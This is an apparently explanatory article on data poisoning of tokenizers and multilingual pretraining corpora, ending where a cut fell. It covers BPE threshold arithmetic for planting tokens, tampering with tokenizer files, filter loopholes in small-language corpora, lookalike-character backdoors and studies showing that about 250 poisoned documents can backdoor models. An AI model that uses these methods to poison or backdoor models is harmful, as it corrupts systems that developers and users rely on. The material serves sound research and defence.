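# Poisoning of tokenizer vocabularies and multilingual pretraining data

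## How text becomes tokens, and where poison can enter

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes, all drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The tokenizer, a separate program with its own data file, converts text into the numbers that stand for tokens and back. Developers build both the vocabulary and the model from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish a page. Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. The tokenizer can also be attacked. Outsiders can influence which strings become tokens, and someone with access to the tokenizer's file can change which token a number stands for, even long after training has ended.

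### From a web page to tokens and back

Suppose a small harbour's website says "The ferry leaves at nine." A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page into an archive. Common Crawl, a public archive, supplies the raw material for many training sets, and *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) documents one process for turning it into training text. Software drops addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, extracts the text from the page's code and guesses its language. Later steps remove near-duplicates and apply crude tests of quality, such as how often words repeat within a document or how many lines end in punctuation, but no step checks whether the statement about the ferry is true.

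If the page survives, the tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens. A frequent word such as "leaves" is usually a single token, while the ferry's name, if rare, is split into several. Each token has a token ID, its number in the vocabulary. The model has a table with one row for each ID, and that row is the token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the token. From this point on, the network computes only with embeddings, not letters.

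At each position, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, including the embeddings, to make the token that actually follows more probable. To generate text, the trained model repeatedly picks a token ID and adds it to the sequence, and the tokenizer looks up the string for each ID. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, an article from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) points out that this lookup is the last step before the output reaches a user or a tool that will execute it.

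### How byte-pair encoding learns a vocabulary

Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE began in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to machine translation in 2016 (*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, 2026). The common byte-level version starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, so it can encode any string in any script.

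*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The program first splits the training text into words and does not merge tokens across word boundaries (some recent tokenizers relax this rule and learn tokens of several words). It then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, replaces the most frequent pair with a new token throughout the text and counts again. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", which can then merge with "e" to form "the". The program records each merge in order in a merge list, and stops when the vocabulary reaches the developer's chosen size. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

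Strings enter the vocabulary solely because they occur often in the sample, whether they are ordinary words, web shop boilerplate or casino advertisements. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens for text in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, up from 102,400 in the developer's previous model. When built from the same text, a larger vocabulary includes strings that occur less often. The theory section calculates how many occurrences a string needs.

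Developers must build the tokenizer before training the model, because the model trains on token IDs and needs one embedding row for each ID. They usually train the tokenizer on a sample of text. *How Much is Enough?* (2025) compared tokenizers trained on between 1 and 900 gigabytes of text and found diminishing returns from additional data. The skewed distribution of words largely explains this. *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) used 175 gigabytes of English text, in which the 700,000 most frequent of some 58 million different words and word-like chunks made up 99 per cent of all occurrences.

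An attacker can benefit if the tokenizer's training data has a different mixture from the model's. A smaller sample alone does not help, since random sampling keeps the proportions of the whole. Developers often weight languages and code differently for the tokenizer and the model, and they rarely publish either mixture. Hayase and colleagues found a way to estimate the tokenizer's mixture from its merge list. Each merge must have been the most frequent pair when it was added, which gives an inequality about the unknown proportions, and thousands of these inequalities together determine the proportions closely. On tokenizers with known mixtures, this method was two to five orders of magnitude more accurate than simpler ones, so its estimates for commercial tokenizers deserve some trust. By these estimates, the training data was 99 per cent English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63 per cent code for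 GPT-3.5's and 39 per cent non-English text for GPT-4o's.

The vocabulary stays fixed after training. The weights are trained to treat one particular number as "ferry", so reordering the list would turn the model's input and output into nonsense. Developers also save work by reusing existing tokenizers. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) criticises this default because the reused tokenizer often suits the new languages or subject badly. Llama 3's tokenizer copied its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and added 27,744 of its own. *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a post by NVIDIA's security testers, says that one tokenizer may serve hundreds of derivative models.

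When a new model reuses an existing tokenizer, the vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appear in the model's training text, and their embeddings then stay close to untrained. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), models that reuse a large external tokenizer but train from scratch on different data are among those with the most under-trained tokens.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

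The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data, and the developer then trains on it as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and its parameters. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) classifies an attack as model poisoning if the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model, even if the attack also used poisoned data.

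Availability poisoning, as NIST calls it, degrades a model's results on all inputs, so the usual performance measurements tend to reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. A broader variant covers a whole group of inputs, which in a language model could mean slanted answers about one company or one election. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be an odd word that nobody would type by chance, or a broader pattern such as a sentence structure.

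NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input, since somebody has to supply the trigger. With language models, however, attackers don't always need to control the later input. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the behaviour appears on any prompt that meets some condition, such as discussing politics. Ordinary users then trigger it themselves, which blurs the distinction between a backdoor and a bias on a particular topic.

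The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. The rate depends on how that behaviour is counted. A program can count an exact word, but somebody has to decide which outputs are insulting enough to count as an insulting tone, so two studies that both report 80 per cent may have measured different things. Researchers usually also report clean performance, which is how well the poisoned model does on ordinary inputs, because a model that fails everywhere raises suspicion. Persistence is how much of the effect survives new conditions, such as further training on clean data. Other terms are less settled. For example, Fendley and colleagues found authors using "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small share of the data.

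### Four points of entry

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, object that the word "poisoning" doesn't specify what the attacker poisons. They distinguish an adversary who can influence a corpus from one who can tamper with released files, including tokenizers. Together, such adversaries can reach a model through its training text, the tokenizer's training text, the released tokenizer file, or a later change to the vocabulary.

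The model's training text is the most exposed to poisoning. An attacker needs no access to the developer, only the ability to write on pages that a crawler will visit and that the filters will let through. NIST considers it possible for an adversary with limited money to control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. The poisoned text changes the model's weights through the developer's own training run. The training experiments address how many documents this takes.

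To poison the tokenizer's training text, an attacker must get a string into the sample often enough for the tokenizer to merge it into a single token. This is harder to arrange because the sample is usually secret and, if the developer reuses an old tokenizer, was drawn years earlier. The attack changes the vocabulary before any model weights exist. Every model later trained with that vocabulary has an embedding row for the planted token, but training barely updates the row if the string is rare in the model's own training text.

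Accidental cases suggest that a single prolific source can shape a tokenizer's vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined the under-trained tokens of StarCoder2, a model for program code, and found that 44 per cent of them were variable names or parts of variable names. It argues that a tokenizer less closely fitted to a few large code repositories would avoid such tokens. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses a vocabulary's rare entries to infer whether a given dataset was part of the tokenizer's training text. An outsider who wants to shape a commercial tokenizer's vocabulary on purpose still has to get text into its training sample.

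The released tokenizer file offers a much more direct route. It is plain text, it is stored with the weights in the model's repository, and common software loads it automatically. An attacker who can write to that repository, to the copy on a user's machine or to the process that packages the finished service can alter the file without changing the weights. NVIDIA distinguishes two kinds of attack. In an encoding attack, the altered file passes the model the number of a different word from the one the user typed. In a decoding attack, the model computes the right number, but the file supplies the wrong string. Either attack is hardly poisoning under NIST's definition, since training is over, and is more like tampering with software on its way to the customer. The altered file can still spread to other models, because fine-tuning, the further training by which others adapt a released model,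 does not rebuild the vocabulary. Derived models therefore inherit the file, as Divyanshu warns.

Developers do sometimes change a vocabulary, for example to add a language. If they extend it by learning more merges, as Llama 3's developers did, the text behind those merges gives outsiders another chance to earn a token. A tokenizer transplant works differently. It fits the vocabulary of one model (the donor) to another (the base) by computing new embeddings, in many cases without any training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, explain the usual method. The tool takes a token that only the donor has and expresses its embedding *x* as a weighted sum over tokens that both models share:

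*x* ≈ Σ β<sub>j</sub> d<sub>j</sub>

Here d<sub>j</sub> is the donor's vector for shared token *j* and β<sub>j</sub> is a coefficient. The tool keeps the coefficients, swaps in the base model's vectors b<sub>j</sub> for the same shared tokens, and writes Σ β<sub>j</sub> b<sub>j</sub> into the base model as the new token's embedding. The two models arrange their vectors differently, so a combination that is inconspicuous in the donor may be very prominent in the base. An attacker who exploits this must control the donor's tokenizer and one added embedding row, and be able to read the base model's weights, which are public for open models. The victim runs the tool, which adds one row to the base model and leaves its existing weights unchanged.

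### Assembling a multilingual corpus

Some languages have far more text than others. Penedo and colleagues classified about 40 per cent of the documents they extracted from Common Crawl as English. From 96 snapshots taken between 2013 and April 2024, their pipeline produced about five billion non-English documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script.

Language identification comes early in the process, and its errors affect small languages most. If a classifier mislabels one in a thousand pages of a large language as a small related language, the mislabelled pages can outnumber the genuine ones. Penedo and colleagues report that such pages sometimes make up more than 90 per cent of a small language's corpus. Their pipeline sets a separate confidence threshold for each language, between 0.3 and 0.9. For Swahili, a threshold near 0.3 gave the best models, and even that lenient setting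 discarded almost 65 per cent of the data.

The filters also need reference text, which comes mostly from Wikipedia. In some languages, Wikipedia contained so much English that English words got into the automatically generated lists of common words. About a third of the languages still looked contaminated at the end, because over a tenth of their documents contained none of the words typical of the language. In those languages, the pipeline removed such documents unless the page's web address included the language's code or name. This exception keeps scarce text, but an attacker could exploit it by registering a site with a qualifying address.

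After removing duplicates, the pipeline repeats some documents up to ten times. The number of repeats depends on how many copies it originally found and how well documents with that many copies did in the filters. How often a page appears in the training data can therefore differ considerably from how often it appeared on the web.

Very little text remains for most languages. Only 203 of the 1,868 combinations have 10,000 documents or more, and about three quarters have no more than a thousand. A hundred planted pages that pass the filters would be one in 50 million documents across the whole collection, but at least one in eleven in any corpus of a thousand documents or fewer. Only training experiments can show whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned documents decides the outcome. The clean text is also narrow. In 70 per cent of the combinations, more than half of the documents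 come from sites related to the Bible or to Wikipedia, so there may be no independent page on the subject that an attacker chooses.

The vocabulary also covers low-resource languages poorly because, as Alqahtani and colleagues note, merges follow frequency and common forms dominate. The few tokens such a language gets come from a small pool of text, so one repetitive site can strongly influence them.

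Damage of this sort may also go unnoticed for longer. General degradation shows up in performance measurements, as NIST notes, but only if someone takes them. Penedo and colleagues tried 197 existing tests in nine languages, including Chinese, French and Russian, and found 84 that gave a reliable signal early in training. Most of the other languages in their collection have no comparable tests.

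## Theory: what token collisions are and what it takes to plant a token

The term "token collision" has no settled meaning. In computing generally, a collision means that two different inputs receive the same code. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) uses the word for almost the reverse, where two sequences of token IDs decode to the same text. The term could also describe words from two languages that share a token, or ordinary text that the tokenizer wrongly treats as a control signal. All of these can happen without an attacker. Planting a token is a different problem, which depends on how often strings occur. The arithmetic of BPE determines how many times a string must occur to get its own token, and which words lose theirs to make room for it.

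### Four kinds of collision

In a lossy encoding, different strings receive the same token IDs. Some older tokenizers support a limited set of characters and replace anything else with a single "unknown" token. If such a tokenizer supports no emoji, a message ending with a ship emoji and the same message ending with a balloon become identical. Normalisation, which tidies text before the tokenizer splits it, can have the same effect. In Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the world's characters, é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. Many tokenizers deliberately convert both to one form, which is harmless. Lowercasing is riskier, because "Polish" and "polish" mean different things. Adding all 256 byte values to the vocabulary removes the need for an unknown token, as *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) points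 out, but it does not restore what normalisation has removed.

In a multiple tokenization, different ID sequences decode to the same string. Canonne and colleagues give the example of "a!=b", which GPT-2's tokenizer can represent as three tokens ("a", "!=", "b") or four ("a", "!", "=", "b"). The encoder always picks the same sequence for a given string, called the canonical tokenization, but a model generates one token at a time and can produce the same text with a different sequence.

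Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured how often models produce the same text as different token sequences. They asked commercial and open models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia texts, and sent every prompt 100 times. One open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced the same German sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28. Since providers charge by the token, one customer could pay up to 15 per cent more than another for identical German text. The problem was more common in less widely used languages. With one OpenAI model, at least 7 per cent of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili led to identical text with different token counts. This also affects security, because a filter that looks for a fixed sequence of token IDs can miss a string that a search of the decoded text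 would find.

A shared word is a token that represents unrelated words in two languages. For example, "pain" means suffering in English and bread in French. If the vocabulary contains it as a single token, both words have the same ID and embedding, and the model can distinguish them only by the surrounding text. The training experiments are needed to determine whether poison can spread between languages through such words.

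In a control-token collision, ordinary text encodes to a reserved token. Models use such tokens as signals, for example to mark the end of a document or the start of a user's turn. If a programming tutorial prints the end-of-document marker and the tokenizer converts it into the reserved ID, the model receives an end-of-document signal partway through the tutorial. Here the collision only breaks the tutorial, but the same confusion would let an outsider's text pass for a signal from the software. Developers try to prevent that with separate defences.

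### The formal conditions on a tokenizer

*The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) defines a tokenizer as a pair of maps, an encoder τ that turns strings into token sequences and a decoder κ that turns token sequences into strings. Either map may be random, assigning each input a probability distribution over possible outputs. The ordinary BPE encoder always returns the same sequence for the same string.

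Let p be the true probability distribution of texts. A developer who trains on tokens does not estimate p directly. The encoder turns p into a distribution over token sequences, q = τp, and training yields estimates of q. An estimator is consistent if, as the estimates improve, the probability it gives to each sequence converges to the true one. Users want text, so the decoder then converts the estimates back. Gastaldi and colleagues prove that a consistent estimator of q gives a consistent estimator of p after decoding if and only if

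κτp = p

In words, encoding and then decoding every text must leave the probability of each text unchanged. They call a tokenizer that meets this condition consistent with respect to p.

An encoder that gives two strings the same token sequence can break the condition. Suppose there are only two texts, "Polish" with probability 0.7 and "polish" with probability 0.3. A lowercasing encoder gives both the same ID, and the decoder must return a single string for that ID, say "polish". After the round trip, "polish" has probability 1 and "Polish" has probability 0. More training data cannot correct this, because the model converges to these wrong probabilities.

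A consistent tokenizer can still get individual texts wrong. Gastaldi and colleagues describe one that swaps two equally probable texts and returns every other text correctly. It is consistent because the swap leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Their stricter condition, exactness, requires κτ to be the identity, so that encoding and then decoding any text returns it unchanged. They prove that exactness is equivalent to consistency with respect to every possible distribution. An exact tokenizer's encoder must be injective, meaning it never gives two different strings the same token sequence.

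Exactness is easy to test on a sample of text but protects poorly against tampering. If someone swaps two words' IDs in a tokenizer file, the model receives the wrong ID for each, but the decoder uses the same altered file to convert that ID back to the original word, so the text still passes the test. The theorem does not help because it concerns estimates of the distribution that the encoder produces, whereas this model learned from the old encoder.

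A tokenizer can be exact even if a text has several tokenizations, since a decoder may map several sequences to one string. The model then divides the text's probability among those sequences. If every fragment of "the" is a token, the word can be tokenized in four ways, and a string of *L* letters in up to 2<sup>*L*−1</sup>. Gastaldi and colleagues note that neural models cannot assign a probability of exactly zero, so unusual tokenizations always get some of the probability. To find how likely a model is to write a particular planted sentence, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all its tokenizations. The canonical tokenization alone gives only a lower bound, as does Canonne and colleagues' method, which adds up alternatives over short stretches of the sequence.

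A shared word does not violate any of these conditions. English "pain" and French "pain" are the same string, so an exact tokenizer correctly encodes them the same way, and any confusion arises in the model. Control tokens fit this account if reserved markers are treated as extra symbols beyond the 256 byte values, as *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* suggests. A tokenizer that assigns the reserved ID to both the marker and its typed spelling then maps two inputs to the same output, so its encoder is no longer injective.

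### Lookalike characters as triggers in 2021

An early backdoor experiment used the unknown token. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced a few letters in a text with other Unicode characters that look the same or almost the same, such as a Cyrillic letter for a Latin one. A human reader would probably not notice the change. The tokenizer of BERT, a language model widely used at the time, did not recognise the altered words and replaced them with the unknown token. The model learned to associate that token with the attacker's chosen output.

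The attacker in this experiment controlled less than 3 per cent of the training data and did not need to know the model's architecture or weights. Li and colleagues left the tokenizer unchanged and fine-tuned existing models on three tasks, each with its own definition of success.

| Task | Poisoned share of the training data | What counted as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.3% (87 comments) | The model labels a toxic comment harmless | 97.9% |
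| English–French translation | 0.05% (about 20,000 sentence pairs) | The translation contains a sentence the attacker chose | Close to 100% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.03% (27 question–answer pairs) | The model gives exactly the attacker's answer | Over 90% |

Performance on clean inputs hardly changed. In the question-answering task, the attacker had to insert the chosen answer into the passage as well as a few odd letters into the question.

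The translation models learned the trigger's position as well as its content. When they were trained with three altered characters at the start of a sentence, the attack succeeded in 99.8 per cent of tests with the trigger at the start, 35.6 per cent with it at a random position and 5.7 per cent with it at the end. The unknown token alone was therefore not a sufficient trigger.

The collision gave the attacker some flexibility, since many different lookalikes become the same token and any of them might work. It also made the trigger less specific, because a harmless character that the tokenizer doesn't know would produce that token too. A byte-level tokenizer has no unknown token, so it would turn a lookalike into an unusual sequence of byte tokens. That sequence might still serve as a trigger, but the 2021 figures don't measure how well it would work. Those figures also come from fine-tuning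 on small tasks, which is very different from pretraining a large language model.

### How many occurrences a token costs

A small example shows how many copies of a string an attacker needs. Suppose the tokenizer's training sample consists of six two-letter words: "an" 40 times, "to" 30, "me" 20, "ki" 12, "ur" 10 and "wo" 9. The tokenizer starts with single letters, and the developer allows six merges. Each word needs one merge, so all six become tokens and the sample is 121 tokens long.

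An attacker now adds the string "zqx" 11 times. The pairs "zq" and "qx" each occur 11 times, and no other word contains them. BPE first merges the four most frequent words as before. It then merges one of the tied pairs, say "zq", and finally joins "zq" to "x", a pair that also occurs 11 times. This uses up the six merges.

| Merge | Clean sample | "zqx" added 8 times | "zqx" added 11 times |
|---|---|---|---|
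| 1 | an (40) | an (40) | an (40) |
| 2 | to (30) | to (30) | to (30) |
| 3 | me (20) | me (20) | me (20) |
| 4 | ki (12) | ki (12) | ki (12) |
| 5 | ur (10) | ur (10) | zq (11) |
| 6 | wo (9) | wo (9) | zqx (11) |

"Ur" and "wo" now take two tokens each time they occur, which adds 10 + 9 = 19 tokens. With only 8 copies of "zqx", all six words outrank the planted pairs and the vocabulary does not change.

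The general rule follows from the order of the merges. Let *M* be the number of merges, let c<sub>1</sub> ≥ c<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ c<sub>M</sub> be the counts at which BPE makes them in the clean sample, and let *k* be the number of merges that the planted string needs. If the string occurs *n* times and shares no pairs with other words, it is certain to become a token when

*n* > c<sub>M−k+1</sub>

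In that case, at most *M* − *k* clean merges can come before the planted ones, which leaves *k* places free. In the example, *M* is 6 and *k* is 2, so *n* must be greater than c<sub>5</sub>, which is 10. If *n* is less than c<sub>6</sub>, which is 9, the attack fails completely. With exactly 9 or 10 copies, the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties, and the attacker may get only the fragment "zq".

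Strings made from existing tokens are easier to plant. "Toan" needs only one merge because "to" and "an" are already tokens. Ten copies are enough, and they displace only "wo" from the vocabulary. Planting "zqx" also adds "zq", which never occurs outside "zqx" in the sample and so takes up a place without being useful.

BPE has worked as intended, since the new vocabulary encodes the poisoned sample in 151 tokens and the old one would need 154. The clean text, however, now takes 140 tokens instead of 121. A developer who checks how compactly a tokenizer encodes its own training sample would see no sign of the attack.

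*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* states the principle for samples of any size. In its model, a string becomes a token exactly when its frequency reaches a threshold θ, which depends on the size of the vocabulary. If the string already occurs *B* times in everyone else's text, an attacker has to supply the remaining θ − *B* occurrences, or none if *B* is already at least θ. The paper calls this model an idealisation. In real BPE, each merge changes which pairs are available for the next, so strings do not enter the vocabulary independently.

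Experiments with real tokenizers support the idea that a single website can decide whether a rare string becomes a token. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers on pages from a random half of 4,133 websites, then tried to tell from the vocabulary whether a given site had been included. Their best method relied on rare strings found mostly on one site. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.69 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.77 with 200,000. A method that compared the order of the merges did no better than guessing, because a single site barely affects the overall order. The samples were small, and an average site supplied about one page in 2,000. One site would make up a much smaller share of the sample behind a commercial tokenizer and so have much less influence.

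Larger vocabularies lower the threshold for planting a token. Tong and colleagues found that, after roughly the first 9,800 merges, a token's frequency is proportional to 1/*i*<sup>α</sup>, where *i* is its position in the merge list. The exponent α was 2.8 for their largest vocabulary. At that rate, the token at position 200,000 occurs about a seventh as often as the one at position 100,000.

The threshold grows in proportion to the sample, so the attacker's string must make up a certain share of the text rather than appear a fixed number of times. But BPE counts every occurrence of a string, even within one document, so a page that repeats it a thousand times counts as much as a thousand pages that each use it once, provided the page passes the filters against repetitive text.

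### Why rare words and small languages lose their tokens

A planted token displaces the last entry in the merge list, so "an" and "to" in the example were never at risk. In real vocabularies, many words from small languages are near the end of the list, because a word's count is the amount of text in its language multiplied by the word's share of that text.

Suppose a sample contains 5 billion words of a large language and 10 million of a small one, and a word must occur at least 1,000 times to get a token. In the large language, that is one in every 5 million words, so even some very obscure words get tokens. In the small language, it is one in every 10,000, so many everyday words don't.

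Suppose planted strings displace one word from each language, and each word was previously a single token and occurs about 1,000 times in the sample. If each word now splits into two tokens, each adds about 1,000 tokens to the encoded sample. That is one extra token per 5 million words in the large language and one per 10,000 in the small language, a rate 500 times as high. Most of the displaced tokens may still come from large languages or program code, because these supply most of the vocabulary.

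If developers count a small language's text ten times, a word needs only 100 real occurrences to reach the threshold of 1,000, so more of the language's vocabulary becomes safe from displacement. This weighting also helps an attacker who plants text in that language, since 100 copies of a string now count as 1,000.

### Whether a planted token harms the model

The threshold rule predicts which strings become tokens, but not how a model trained with the new vocabulary will behave. That behavior depends heavily on whether the planted string also occurs in the model's own training text.

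If a string occurs only in the tokenizer's sample, its token remains under-trained. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) cites earlier work that linked mismatches between the tokenizer's sample and the model's training data to glitch tokens, which can disrupt a model's output. This matters only if someone enters the string, and hardly anyone would type "zqx" by accident. Audits of released vocabularies have found under-trained tokens that came from spam and other unwanted text.

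If the string occurs in both the tokenizer's and the model's training data, the model learns from whatever text the attacker wrote around it, and the attacker has a single ID, with its own embedding, that ordinary text never uses. This may be the more common case because the tokenizer's training data is typically representative of the model's, according to Tong and colleagues. It isn't clear that planting a token is worth the effort, since "zqx" would still reach the model as an unusual sequence of IDs without its own token, and a backdoor trigger can be longer than one token.

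Displacement could do harm without any trigger, since it affects everyone who uses the displaced words. But models routinely process split words, and the theory gives no figure for how much worse a model performs when a common word takes two tokens. Losing the tokens for a few words would probably make no measurable difference to performance in a large language. Damage seems more plausible in a small language, which has fewer tokens to lose, but that is a guess.

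An experiment could settle these questions by building one tokenizer from clean text and another from text with planted strings, training otherwise identical models with each, and comparing the results. Only some of the models should train on the planted strings, so that the effect of the token can be separated from that of the poisoned text. No one appears to have published an experiment that deliberately poisons a tokenizer's training text and then trains a model with the resulting tokenizer, though this is based on only a limited search of preprints. Tong and colleagues built tokenizers with and without text from particular websites, but they trained no language models with them. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) implants a backdoor by altering the tokenizer of an already trained model, so it gives no evidence about planted tokens that are present from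 the start of training.

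## Training experiments: poisoned text in pretraining data

Several groups have mixed a known amount of planted text into the pretraining data of a fairly small model, then tested whether the model picked up the planted behaviour. Pretraining is the long first stage of training and uses mostly web text. In post-training, developers use much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets to turn the model into a chatbot, or into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands. Someone who can only write on the web can poison the pretraining data but usually not the post-training data, so the planted behaviour has to survive post-training to affect users.

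### How outsiders get text into a corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to poison well-known datasets. The first targets datasets that are only lists of web addresses, whose pages each user downloads separately. If a listed site's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset later. The second targets Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of its articles. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in the copy that developers use, even if volunteers soon revert it on the site. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2025) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia this way.

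The effect of those edits also depends on Wikipedia's share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) equates them with about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open training dataset, which implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4 per cent of its text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. At that share, the edits would affect about 0.004 per cent of the documents. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is based on tokens and the other on documents, and developers often repeat Wikipedia in training. Still, the share of training data that an attacker could poison through Wikipedia now appears much smaller than the older figure suggests.

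Graf and colleagues therefore turned to the comment sections of other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and, on their own copies, replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers of about 37 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3. Of all the pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. Text extraction kept the planted text in 71.9 per cent of those cases, and 5.5 per cent of the extracted pages passed every filter. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

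0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. They assume that every page with a comment system is open to the attacker, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. The estimate is also for an English corpus, because the filters discard any page that a classifier gives less than a 65 per cent chance of being English.

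The same analysis ruled out online advertisements because the crawler's extracted text does not include them. It also found that having a model rewrite web pages before training removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. Observational studies of web data are needed to establish whether anyone is already planting poisoned text on purpose.

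### From a fixed share to a fixed number of documents

Zhang and colleagues say they were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist in a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens and consisted of invented chats between a user and an assistant. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers, one marked as better.

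| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Did it survive post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including any private text in it | Yes | Yes |
| Preferring one product to another, or getting a fact wrong | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |

The researchers counted an answer as gibberish if a second, clean model gave it a perplexity above 100. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 100 means the clean model gave a typical token a probability of about 1 per cent. For the biased comparisons, they checked whether the poisoned model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the opposite one, which is a weaker test than having the model write an answer.

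The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned. But if an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the corpus, large models would be hard to poison, because even 0.1 per cent of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens.

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, regardless of the set's size. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

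The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already indicated visibly broken text. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

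These models only learned to break down when they saw a trigger, which may be among the easiest behaviours to plant, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through, instead of pretraining a new model. In each poisoned text, a trigger of three Latin-sounding words was placed at a random point and followed by 300 tokens of German. The poisoned share varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model then took fewer steps on poisoned data.

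In a related test, they gave Pythia batches made up entirely of poisoned texts after about a quarter, half and nearly all of its pretraining. Four batches, or about 4,100 texts at 1,024 per batch, were enough regardless of how much clean text came before. Such dense poisoning is inefficient, so this isn't a minimum, but it shows that the figure of 250 from the gibberish experiment can't simply be applied to other behaviours.

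The number also stayed nearly constant when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German in more than 80 per cent of triggered tests after between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, in which *n* is the size of the training set and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

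success rate = (2/*n*)<sup>*e*</sup>, where *e* = 0.9<sup>*β*</sup>

As *β* grows, *e* approaches 0 and the success rate approaches 1. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in *n* adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. The formula only describes the range they tested, and they warn that small changes in the data can produce a different formula. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90.

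### Teaching a behaviour that never appears in the data

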